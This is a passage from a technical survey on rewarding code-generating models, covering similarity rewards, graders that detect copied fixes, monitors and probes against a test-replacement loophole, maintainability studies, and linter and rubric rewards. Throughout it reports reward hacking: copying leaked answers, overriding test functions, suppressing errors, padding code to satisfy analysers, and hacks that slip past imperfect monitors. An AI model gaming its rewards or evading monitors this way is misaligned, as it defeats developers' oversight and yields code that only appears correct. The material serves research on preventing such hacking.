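The reference also has to be correct. The MiMo team checked that the relevant tests failed without the reference patch and passed with it, and that eight reruns gave the same results. These checks catch a reference that doesn't work, but not one that passes because the tests are weak. If D were the reference and no test contained a duplicate, the similarity reward would be higher for D's buggy code than for any correct program.

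### Misconduct that the final code doesn't show

A patch that an agent copied can be identical to one it worked out itself. Any reward that depends only on the submitted code, whether it uses tests, similarity or a discriminator, must therefore give both the same score. The evidence of copying is in the agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning, commands and results.

For most of its coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* describes a grader agent that reads these records. The agent compares all the attempts in a group that contains both passes and failures, inspects the code and can run further tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets that attempt's reward to 0 before the system computes the advantages.

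Rejecting a copied fix before calculating advantages, rather than after, changes what the policy learns. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one copied fix, one honest fix and six failures, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. If the copied fix counts as a success, both fixes get +0.75. If the grader first sets the copied fix's reward to 0, that fix gets −0.125 and the honest one gets +0.875. Dropping the copied fix's advantage after the calculation would leave the honest fix at +0.75 and wouldn't discourage copying.

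The grader also ranks the passing attempts by quality, without requiring them to match the reference. In audits of models trained without the grader, the team found more and more workarounds aimed at passing tests, such as suppressing error messages and loosening checks on input. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the scope of the request. The team gives no figures for these audits.

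Training can quickly spread behavior that a grader overlooks. In another part of their training, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade office tasks. One attempt got full marks even though the system had rejected 90 of the agent's tool calls as malformed over 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 attempts contained rejected calls, which occurred in 94.3% of turns. Smaller penalties didn't stop the problem from returning, and training became stable only after the team ended attempts with no reward at the first malformed call. The malformed calls were poor work rather than cheating, but a grader that ignores how an agent reached its result could reinforce cheating in the same way.

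### Repairing tests, penalties and monitors

There are more direct ways to prevent hacks than rewarding similarity, and *Steering RL Training* compares several of them. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The training environment had a deliberate loophole that let a program replace the function used to test it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of cases. With the loophole open, it learned to hack in every training run, usually within 80 to 100 steps.

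The benchmark tested two ways of using a monitor. A penalty lowers a flagged program's reward, while screening removes the program from the update. The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they had access to the loophole, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Hacking rate after training |
|---|---|
| Loophole open, no defence | 79% |
| Loophole closed during training | about 0% |
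| Perfect monitor, penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| Monitor with 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% |
| Probe, penalty | 0% |

Closing the loophole during training worked well, and the model didn't start hacking when the loophole was reopened for the evaluation. The perfect monitors worked about as well and, surprisingly, produced models that were slightly better at programming. But to use such monitors, developers would have to know exactly which hack to look for, and they usually don't.

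Perfect screening left a little hacking because it removed only programs that were both wrong and replaced the test function. Correct programs that replaced it still earned a reward, so the behaviour became more common. A gated similarity reward has the same gap, since it doesn't penalise an attempted hack when the solution is also correct.

The probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it prevented hacking better than the monitor with 90% accuracy. The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors. No run with the probe penalty produced more than three hacks, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms, whereas the 90% monitor missed about a tenth of the hacks.

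In one run, those misses made hacking earn more on average than failing honestly. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and one that it missed earned 3.5. The average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.8, while an honest program that failed earned 0.5. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have cut the hack's average to −0.1, but honest programs that the monitor wrongly flagged would also have lost more reward.

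Using a language model as a judge involved a similar tradeoff. Its accuracy during training was only about 50%, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalising the solutions it flagged still gave some protection against hacking, but when those solutions were screened out instead, two of the three runs ended in hacking. With either method, the model being trained learned less about programming. Across the benchmark, less accurate monitors generally produced models that were worse at programming, probably because they penalised or discarded more legitimate solutions.

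The benchmark didn't include a similarity reward, but a tree measure would probably make both kinds of error here. The simplest version of the hack adds a test function that does nothing, which might take three nodes. Adding those nodes to a 40-node program that matches the reference would only lower the similarity from 1 to 1 − 3/83, or 0.96. The measure would still give low scores to programs like B that don't contain the hack.

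When developers know what is wrong with the tests, repairing them is the better first step. The MiMo team tried to find such faults at scale by having an agent attempt each task four times. A second agent then independently judged whether each solution was correct and compared its verdict with the test result. A disagreement suggested that the tests were too weak or too strict. Stricter tests can expose E without lowering the reward for B, which a similarity measure can't do.

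### Patches and adaptive signals

One objection to all these repairs is that fixing exploits one at a time will fail as training becomes more powerful. Any practical reward only approximates what developers want, so some behaviour they would reject can still earn a high score. Longer tasks and more tools give an agent more ways to earn such a score, and more training lets it try more of them. Developers can fix only the exploits they know about, and on this view, after each fix, further training leads the policy to another exploit.

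MiMo's environments offer some support for this, because more leaks turned up after each round of cleaning until the hack agent found nothing more. A more capable policy might find something that agent missed, so the team kept auditing during training.

Ordinary repairs can remove a lot of hacking now, even if the objection is right in the long run. In the CodeWorld run, over 40% of rewarded attempts relied on reference code available in the environment, and removing those copies doesn't require a perfect reward.

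The main reply to the objection is to use a signal that adapts, such as the discriminator that Damani and colleagues retrain alongside the policy. The policy and discriminator start from the same model, so a stronger policy comes with a stronger discriminator. The discriminator can also learn to penalize a new hack without anyone describing it first. A fixed similarity measure can't adapt, so it would give E 0.59 however often the policy wrote it.

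But retraining can only use the information that the discriminator receives. The discriminator learns which code looks human, so it can detect E if people rarely write such special cases, but it can't detect a copied fix, because a person wrote it. A merged patch records only the result, so to catch the copying, the discriminator would need to compare the agent's actions with demonstrations of how developers work, including the commands they run and the sources they consult.

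## Whether similarity to human code improves maintainability

Tests, edit sizes and similarity scores measure code as the model wrote it, but maintainability shows only when somebody later has to change that code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echoes of AI* that the time a new developer needs to make a change is a useful proxy for maintainability.

A patch can follow a style guide, be easy to read, and make only small edits, yet still be hard to change later. People often use these other properties as proxies for how easy code will be to change.

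### A tidy patch that costs more later

Suppose a shop's program prints invoices and quotes, and the quotes leave out a 10% discount on orders over 100 euros.

```python
def invoice_text(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    if total > 100:
        total *= 0.9
    return f"Total due: {total:.2f}"

def quote_text(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
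    return f"Estimate: {total:.2f}"
```

The smallest fix copies the two discount lines into `quote_text`. A larger fix moves the calculation into a new function that both of the others call:

```python
def discounted_total(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    if total > 100:
        total *= 0.9
    return total

def invoice_text(order):
    return f"Total due: {discounted_total(order):.2f}"

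def quote_text(order):
    return f"Estimate: {discounted_total(order):.2f}"
```

| | Copied lines | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the usual Python style rules | yes | yes |
| Easy to read | yes | yes |
| Lines changed | 2 added | 6 added, 4 removed |
| Places to edit when the discount changes | 2 | 1 |

If the shop raises the discount to 15% and a developer updates only the invoices, customers will get quotes that don't match their bills. A reward for small edits, like the one in CROCODIL, prefers the copied lines anyway. A similarity reward prefers whichever version the expert happened to write. (The copied lines aren't always worse. If the shop later wants different discounts for quotes and invoices, they are the easier version to change.)

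*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives a real example. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and grading criteria. One task asks for a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in the project should use. For multi-line warnings, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

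Both versions print the same text, so a test of the output can't distinguish them, and Claude's version is readable. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, Claude's version will put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen.

### Small edits and necessary edits

Edit size is the easiest of these properties to measure. VARL kept edits close in size to human edits and CROCODIL made them smaller, but neither result shows that the removed edits were unnecessary.

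Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, directly tested whether the changes in coding agents' patches were necessary. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undid each block of changed lines on its own, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but slightly fewer lines of program code. Among the edits that the benchmark's tests either didn't need or couldn't grade, 61% were to test files, 21% were to code and 13% were to documentation.

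The tests the agents added were also useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small artificial bugs in the patched code, these tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. A reward for small edits would discourage models from writing such tests if it counted changes to test files.

The unneeded code is more worrying. On average it made up 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the team probed changed what the program does, for example by raising or hiding an exception on nearby inputs. Models that solved more tasks didn't write less unneeded code, and on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, they tended to write more. Training on tests alone therefore seems unlikely to reduce it.

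It's less clear that human code would be a better model to copy. By the same test, the share of unneeded code was 2.3 percentage points higher in developers' patches than in the agents' patches. A stricter check also counts a block as needed if the developer's patch makes the same change in behaviour. By that check, the share was 4.5 points lower in developers' patches. The check uses the developer's patch as its standard, so it probably favours developers.

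### What maintainers object to

Maintainers review more than a patch's size or style. METR had them review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. When they rejected a patch, they gave a main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Each reason was given for some patches that had passed the tests, so some of the rejections were unrelated to how the code was written.

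Similarity rewards have the best chance of reducing rejections for code quality. These rejections covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards, and a patch merged into the same project should show what those standards are. They also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 was approved barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were for code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

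Maintainers may also prefer small patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that coding agents' performance fixes were accepted more often when they were smaller and removed code. The smaller fixes may have solved easier problems, though, and nobody has tested whether shrinking a given fix makes it more likely to be accepted.

FrontierCode grades correctness, style checks, scope and code quality separately, which should eventually help show where models fall short. Its headline scores don't show this, because a patch gets zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential, such as correctness. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, but newer models have come out since.

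### Building on agent-written code

A maintainer who approves a patch is only predicting that it will be easy to maintain. Patel and colleagues measured what happened when someone next had to change the code.

They took tasks from four benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions each task involved, keeping the names and parameters. A coding agent then rewrote the missing code from a description. They kept only cases where the agent's version passed all the tests that the original passed. The same agent then tried to solve the original benchmark task, starting either from the original developers' code or from the rewritten version.

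Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved when the agent built on human code, then on agent code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
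| FeatBench | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Agent code led to fewer solved tasks in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Some of these differences mean very little. The FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is two tasks, and judging by the percentages, every gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is a single task. SWE-bench Pro is larger, and three of the four models did clearly worse with agent code there. Averaged over the models, the drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

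Patel and colleagues then tried to predict which of the two starting points had succeeded in the 405 usable cases where only one did. Four standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length were almost useless. Two differences in behaviour and effort were better predictors. The odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. Those odds were also 1.88 times as high for each standard step increase in how many more lines the follow-up edit added to the agent's code than to the human code.

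A typical change of this kind is an extra check that raises an error, or a default value where the original would have failed. The code passes the existing tests with or without the change. A language model assigned the labels, and a human auditor agreed with 48 of the 50 that the team checked.

Still, all the predictors together accounted for only a small part of the variation. Another language-model judge examined 262 failures on agent code that differed from the human version in more than style, and it traced only 20.6% of them to that difference. Nearly three-quarters had some other cause that the team didn't identify.

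### Code that is hard to build on, or code that already fails

An agent's later work can suffer because its earlier code is hard to extend or because that code was already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate the two explanations.

The dataset contains 100 sequences of three real changes, drawn from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier patches and once from code with its own. Pan and colleagues ran five coding agents with two language models each, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts.

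Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass. The table splits the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed some of those earlier tests.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
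|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. In the last row, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code than from the developers' code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from inherited test failures, and that code that still passes earlier tests is no worse to build on than the developers' code.

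Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, in 28% of those cases because the agent had produced no valid change. The tests were hidden from the agents, so they had little chance of noticing these failures. They also sometimes copied a fault from the existing code into new code. In one project, an agent split a string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings. When its next task called for similar code, it reused the same method and failed again, although it had solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

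These results seem to conflict with those of Patel and colleagues, who found a disadvantage even though both versions passed the existing tests. Task size may explain part of the difference. Half of the SWE-Maintain projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical developer patch changes 17 lines. Patel and colleagues saw the clearest drops on SWE-bench Pro, where the follow-up task changes about five files on average, which leaves more untested behaviour to get wrong. The language models may also have seen the popular projects in SWE-bench during training, which would make the human version more familiar to them.

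In both experiments the later maintainers were agents. For people, the best evidence comes from Borg and colleagues, whose experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. Others then received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The second group's completion times and code quality didn't differ significantly between solutions written with AI and those written without it. That leaves little for a human-likeness reward to improve, at least in that setting. But the experiment took place in late 2024, and a developer had worked on every solution, so it is weak evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

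### Similar form, different behaviour

If the problems with agent code come mostly from broken or subtly changed behaviour, a structural similarity reward may improve the wrong thing. Suppose the expert's function contains `rates[currency]`, which raises an error for an unknown currency, and the model writes `rates.get(currency, 1.0)`, which silently gives it the same value as the home currency. In a simplified tree of 40 nodes, the change takes four edits and adds three nodes, so the similarity is 1 − 4/83, or 0.95. GRPO would treat this program almost the same as one with a harmless extra variable. Yet Patel and colleagues found that this kind of change predicted failure.

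The line-splitting bug in SWE-Maintain is another example. The developer wrote `return cls(StringIO(data))` and the agent wrote `return cls(diff.splitlines())`. Compared by token, the two lines have a difflib similarity ratio of 0.71, which is above the threshold that difflib's documentation gives for a close match.

Rewarding similarity to human code could improve maintainability, because a program organised like the expert's usually also behaves much like it, even in cases that no test covers. Pan and colleagues describe a task in the parse_crontab project, which was to make a module work under Python 3. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one, but later code relied on the module-wide names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed with the agent's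 version. A similarity reward would have favoured the developer's approach from the start.

That example is slightly unfair to the agent, because the developers who wrote the later code knew the names were there. If they had been building on the agent's version, they would have written different code. The same problem affects the 26% of inherited failures that involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, since some of these only reflect the developers' choice of interface. But in a project where people and agents work together, matching what other contributors expect is still an advantage.

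Pan and colleagues also examined code that passed its earlier tests, looking for features of the agent's earlier change that helped or hindered the next task. Neither changing different files from the developer nor changing more lines predicted trouble. Having already touched the functions that the next task needed did help. This is weak evidence against the case for similarity, since only 36 tasks went wrong in the relevant way and the researchers compared which files changed, not how similar the code was.

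The reference solution could be more useful as a standard of behaviour. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short calls to the changed code, ran them on both the agent's patch and the developer's, and compared the results. A reward could be computed the same way, using unusual and invalid inputs. It would catch `rates.get` and penalise D for its handling of duplicates, but give full marks to B, the correct loop in the running example. Computing it would require running the code, and it would also penalise a model for correcting the expert's mistakes.

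### The quality of the reference

Except by accident, a similarity reward can't make generated code more maintainable than the human solutions it is compared with. Even merged human code is not always good. METR gave reviewers 47 human patches without telling them that the projects had already merged them, and the reviewers approved only about 68%.

The third of the human patches that reviewers rejected were not necessarily bad, since reviewers disagree, a project's standards change over time, and these reviewers worked without the usual automatic checks. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being ready. But a reward based on these patches would treat each one as perfect, including those that a maintainer of the same project would have sent back.

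References also go out of date. The developer's fix in parse_crontab let the module run under both Python 2 and Python 3, which made sense then but is pointless in most new code. SWE-RL's training data goes back to 2015, when many projects still needed such fixes. Other habits make sense only in one project. For example, calling `LOG_WARNING()` works only in the project that defines it. A policy should therefore learn to look for such a function, and comparing the policy's text with a merged patch teaches that only indirectly.

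The filters on training data do little to exclude code that is hard to maintain. SWE-RL removed changes made by bots and trivial changes. For CROCODIL, Zhong and colleagues kept pull requests that changed at most five files, mostly in Rust, and functions of 20 to 200 lines. They then required tests that exercised the function, which reduced 8,235 functions to 2,458. DHRCL uses solutions that pass their tests. These rules select for size, language and correctness, and a hurried fix that duplicates logic can satisfy all of them.

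In the Countdown puzzles, removing the hacks from the demonstrations kept a model from learning to hack. This is the closest evidence on the effect of better references, but it concerns honesty rather than design. To measure the effect on maintainability, researchers could train one model on all merged patches and another on only those that a second maintainer approves, with the same number of tasks in each set.

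### An experiment that would settle more

SWE-RL, VARL's bug-fixing experiment and the Nvidia team's patch experiment trained models to write code that resembled human code in some respect. DHRCL used synthetic reference solutions instead, and CROCODIL rewarded edits that were small compared with a developer's. None of these five projects gave the trained model's code to other people to extend, or to maintainers who didn't know where it came from, so their results can't show whether the reward made code easier to maintain.

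Researchers could now test directly whether rewarding similarity to human code makes generated code easier to maintain. They could train one copy of a model with a reward for passing tests and another with an added reward for similarity, then have each write the first change in a SWE-Maintain sequence. A separate model would attempt the next change in both cases. Counting only cases where both first changes pass their tests would remove the effect of failures inherited from the first change. A third copy, trained with shuffled similarity scores, could serve as a control.

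The main difficulty would be sample size. With 1,996 pairs, Pan and colleagues could measure the difference on new tasks to within about 1.5 points. SWE-Maintain has only 200 later tasks, so comparing two models with one run per task would probably leave an uncertainty of about 5 points, as large as the disadvantage they found for agent code. DHRCL's similarity reward raised the share of problems solved by 0.6 points, and detecting an effect that small on maintainability would require many more tasks or repeated runs.

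## Training for good style when there is no reference

A similarity reward needs a known solution to every training task, and developers often don't have one. A request for a new feature has no merged patch yet, and a private project may have nobody free to write one. Another model can write the missing solutions, but the policy then learns that model's style instead of a person's. The remaining options base the reward on something available for any task, such as an analyser's findings or the code around the change.

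### Linters and quality analysers

Linters such as Pylint check code against a fixed set of rules. Other analysers measure complexity, check types or look for security weaknesses. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) combined many such tools into one reward. Their library runs Pylint and several other programs, along with their own checks for problems such as empty `except` clauses and strings that grow inside a loop.

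Each finding gets a weight for its severity, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding has a weight of 1 and cuts the score to 0.5, while going from nine such findings to ten only lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09. The score therefore mostly separates clean programs from nearly clean ones. The full reward is

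$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where the format score checks for one well-formed block of code and the correctness score is the fraction of tests passed.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with GRPO on 200 Python problems generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the problems involved improving poor starter code. Control runs left out the quality score. The table gives results on problems held out from training.

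| Model | Quality score, control → with quality reward | Correctness score, control → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness didn't suffer, but OLMo's correctness fell by almost nine points. The reward weights may explain this. A tidy function that does nothing can score 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a correct program with one medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or 0.64. A weak model that seldom passes the tests can therefore raise its reward more easily by writing tidier code than by writing correct code.

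A higher analyser score could also result from reward hacking, so Robeyns and Aitchison asked expert annotators to choose the higher-quality solution from pairs written by the two Qwen models, without telling them which model had written which. The annotators preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

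This is some of the best evidence that a style reward without references can produce code people prefer. But the annotators judged the code by eye and didn't have to change it. Type hints and a lack of clutter are easy to see, and the analyser rewards both. The published examples are mixed. In one, the trained model drops an unused import and adds type hints. In another, it imports a module it never uses, and its type hint gives the return type as an integer, although the function returns the text "Overflow" when the result is too large.

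Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues were more cautious with Ruff, another Python linter. They gave its findings a weight of 0.1 and the unit tests 0.7, with 0.1 each for syntax and data-flow match (only the data-flow part needs a reference). If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the tests are pass/fail, a failing program can't outrank a passing one. The method also traces each finding to the tokens responsible, so an unused import lowers the reward only for that line, whereas GRPO normally gives every token in a program the same advantage. But the published results cover only tests and robot tasks, so it's unclear whether the code became cleaner.

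### Satisfying an analyser without improving the code

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early runs that rewarded only quality, the model learned to avoid findings by producing empty code or comments. The finished method, REAL, uses a weighted average of the fraction of tests passed and a quality score, which is 1 if the analysers find nothing and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1. Ouyang and colleagues took a smaller precaution and counted Pylint's findings only for programs that parsed.

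REAL uses MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations, to assess maintainability. A policy can satisfy a rule that requires annotations by labelling every value `Any`, which permits all types and gives the reader no information. Pylint, Ruff and MyPy also let programmers silence a warning with a special comment, so a training system should remove these comments before scoring.

Padding works against any score that divides findings by length. Pylint's default score starts at 10 and loses ten points for each finding per statement, with errors counting five times. Suppose the only findings in the one-line reference from the running example are two missing docstrings. The function has two statements, including the `def` line, so it scores 10 − 10 × 2/2, or 0. The same calculation can take more steps:

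```python
def second_largest(xs):
    distinct = set(xs)
    ordered = sorted(distinct)
    result = ordered[-2]
    return result
```

This version has five statements and the same two missing docstrings, so it scores 6. Some reviewers might like it better, but the score would rise just as much if the extra steps made the code worse. Robeyns and Aitchison's score doesn't have this weakness because it uses the total number of findings. It tends to favor shorter programs instead, since a longer program has more places for something to go wrong. Their trained models wrote shorter code on average than the controls.

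Complexity limits encourage a policy to split functions too finely. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, is roughly the number of branches and loops in a function plus one. A function with 11 branches scores 12 and exceeds a limit of 10. If the policy cuts it into four helpers with 3, 3, 3 and 2 branches, they score 4, 4, 4 and 3, and every function passes. A reader still has to follow all 11 branches, now spread across four functions that may have no purpose of their own.

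*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and adds new experiments, cites similar cases. Effectively empty output earned a perfect score on one maintainability index. In a user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the automatic code revisions that satisfied CodeQL, a widely used analyser.

### How much analyser rewards improve the code

Kadam also trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed their tests and drew no findings. The fair comparison is with the untrained model given the same number of attempts. In the table, "best of four" means that the model wrote four programs and a script chose the one with the fewest weighted findings among those that passed the public tests. Cognitive complexity measures how hard a function's branching and nesting are to follow, and lower is better. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored readability and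 maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Best of four after training | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Single answer | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
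| Gemma 4 26B | Best of four after training | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Compared with best of four alone, training removed another third of the findings. It didn't change complexity by more than the margin of error, and it clearly raised the judge's score for only one of the two models. Human ratings rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Most of the improvement in the judge's score came from choosing among four programs, which needs no reinforcement learning.

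Training did not measurably change correctness on programming contests held after July 2026. On HumanEval+, the larger model's pass rate fell from 96.1% to 88.3%, and the smaller one's rose from 89.2% to 92.9%. Kadam suspects either that the models had seen HumanEval+ in training or that a model near 100% has little room to improve.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 78.6% preference. Robeyns and Aitchison compared single answers from much weaker models, whose code probably had more obvious faults to remove. Kadam found that, across 13 current models, the ones that solved more problems also wrote code with far fewer findings (a correlation of −0.96). Linter rewards may therefore help less as models improve.

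Asking for good code in the prompt is no substitute for training the model to write it. In Kadam's main experiment, adding a quality instruction raised the rate of findings for all four models when they had a single attempt.

### Judges with written rubrics

A language model can judge qualities that no linter measures, and a written rubric can specify which ones. In the invoice example from the previous section, a linter would not flag a discount rule copied into a second function. If the rubric included the line "each pricing rule appears in one place", a competent judge would prefer the shared function. Somebody has to think of that line first, but they don't have to write the solution.

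If criterion k has weight w<sub>k</sub> and the judge gives program y a score r<sub>k</sub>(y) on it, the rubric score is the weighted average

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to train a coding agent. Its rubrics concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it reproduced the bug and checked for side effects after editing, not the style of its code. A stronger model wrote each task's criteria by comparing earlier successful and failed attempts. During training, the judge scored attempts that the system had cut off after a fixed number of turns and had to give evidence for each score.

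Qwen 3.5 9B solved 51.6% of held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified after training with the rubrics, compared with 49.7% after training on the test results of complete attempts. Training with the rubrics also used 52.7% fewer tokens during reinforcement learning. The 1.9-point difference is small, so the rubrics probably did about as well as the tests.

That is surprising, because the two rewards agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60–65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Either the rubrics rewarded useful work that the tests missed, or training worked despite a lot of noise. The method limits the noise by discarding groups of attempts whose rubric scores barely differ and by not dividing by the group's standard deviation.

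Developers also need to set the rubric's weights carefully, because the stronger model tended to give too much weight to secondary matters. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues fitted the weights to test results instead, agreement with the tests on 3,410 held-out pairs rose from 66% to 73%. There are no test results for style, so developers would need to fit a style rubric's weights to a set of human preferences.

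Kadam gives the most useful figures on whether such a judge agrees with human reviewers. Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability, and a second engineer independently rated 383 of them. The two people agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge agreed with their average at 0.70. By this measure the judge was about as reliable as another human reviewer, though Kadam's employer funded the study and also employs the second engineer.

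Kadam also cites a less reassuring study, in which a model's scores for the readability of Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02). Even a score that agrees with human ratings on existing programs may not be safe to train on. In Kadam's own sample, the number of analyser findings tracked his ratings about as closely as the judge did, yet training cut the findings by a third without clearly raising the human ratings.

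A policy can satisfy each criterion in a rubric without writing better code. If one criterion asks for explanatory comments, it can comment on every line, and if another asks for small functions, it can split the code into too many. Judges also tend to favour long answers, and Kadam found no study of code that controlled for this. Masud and colleagues advise counting the judge's score only when the code executes correctly, but the policy can still exploit the judge's biases with code that works.

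### A stand-in reference from the model's own samples

Another option is to let the policy supply its own reference. If it solves a problem many times and one solution keeps coming back, that solution can serve as the target. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, applied this idea to badly written prompts, with typos, substituted words or awkward paraphrases. They trained on the test prompts themselves, without solutions or tests:

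1. The policy rewrites the prompt to remove errors. If the length changes by more than half, the method keeps the original.
2. The policy writes 64 programs for the cleaned prompt.
3. The method parses each program, replaces the programmer's own names with placeholders, and groups programs whose syntax trees are then identical. Programs that don't parse go into groups by shared tokens.
4. The first program in the largest group becomes the target.
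5. The policy writes 32 programs for the original, faulty prompt, and GRPO rewards those close to the target.

Half of the reward is for similarity to the target, a quarter is for producing a code block, and a quarter is for avoiding repetition. Similarity is the average of two measures that compare the generated code with the target. The first is the edit similarity of their text, and the second is the Jaccard similarity of their tokens, which is the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either.

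After 100 training steps, the pass rate rose in all 27 combinations of model, benchmark and type of error. The average gains were 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 points for models with 1.3, 6.7 and 32 billion parameters. The next table shows how much of the gain came from similarity for the smallest model on HumanEval.

| Reward | Typos | Changed words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
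| Format and repetition only | 53.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Similarity only | 50.6% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| All three | 55.5% | 59.1% | 62.2% |

Adding similarity to the other two rewards helped with every type of error, by 2.4 to 5.5 points. On prompts with typos, training with similarity alone did worse than no training. A gap of 2.5 points is only about four of HumanEval's problems.

The method works when the policy's most common solution is more likely to be correct than a random one. Otherwise, training makes the policy worse, and there are no test results to correct it. Suppose 24 of 64 solutions to the running example have the structure of D, which doesn't handle duplicates. Another 20 match the expert's line, and the last 20 are correct loops in ten different forms. Most of the programs are correct, but D's group is the largest, so it becomes the target. A copy of D then gets a similarity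 of 1, while the expert's line gets about 0.85. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many samples can share a bug and that correct programs can end up in separate groups.

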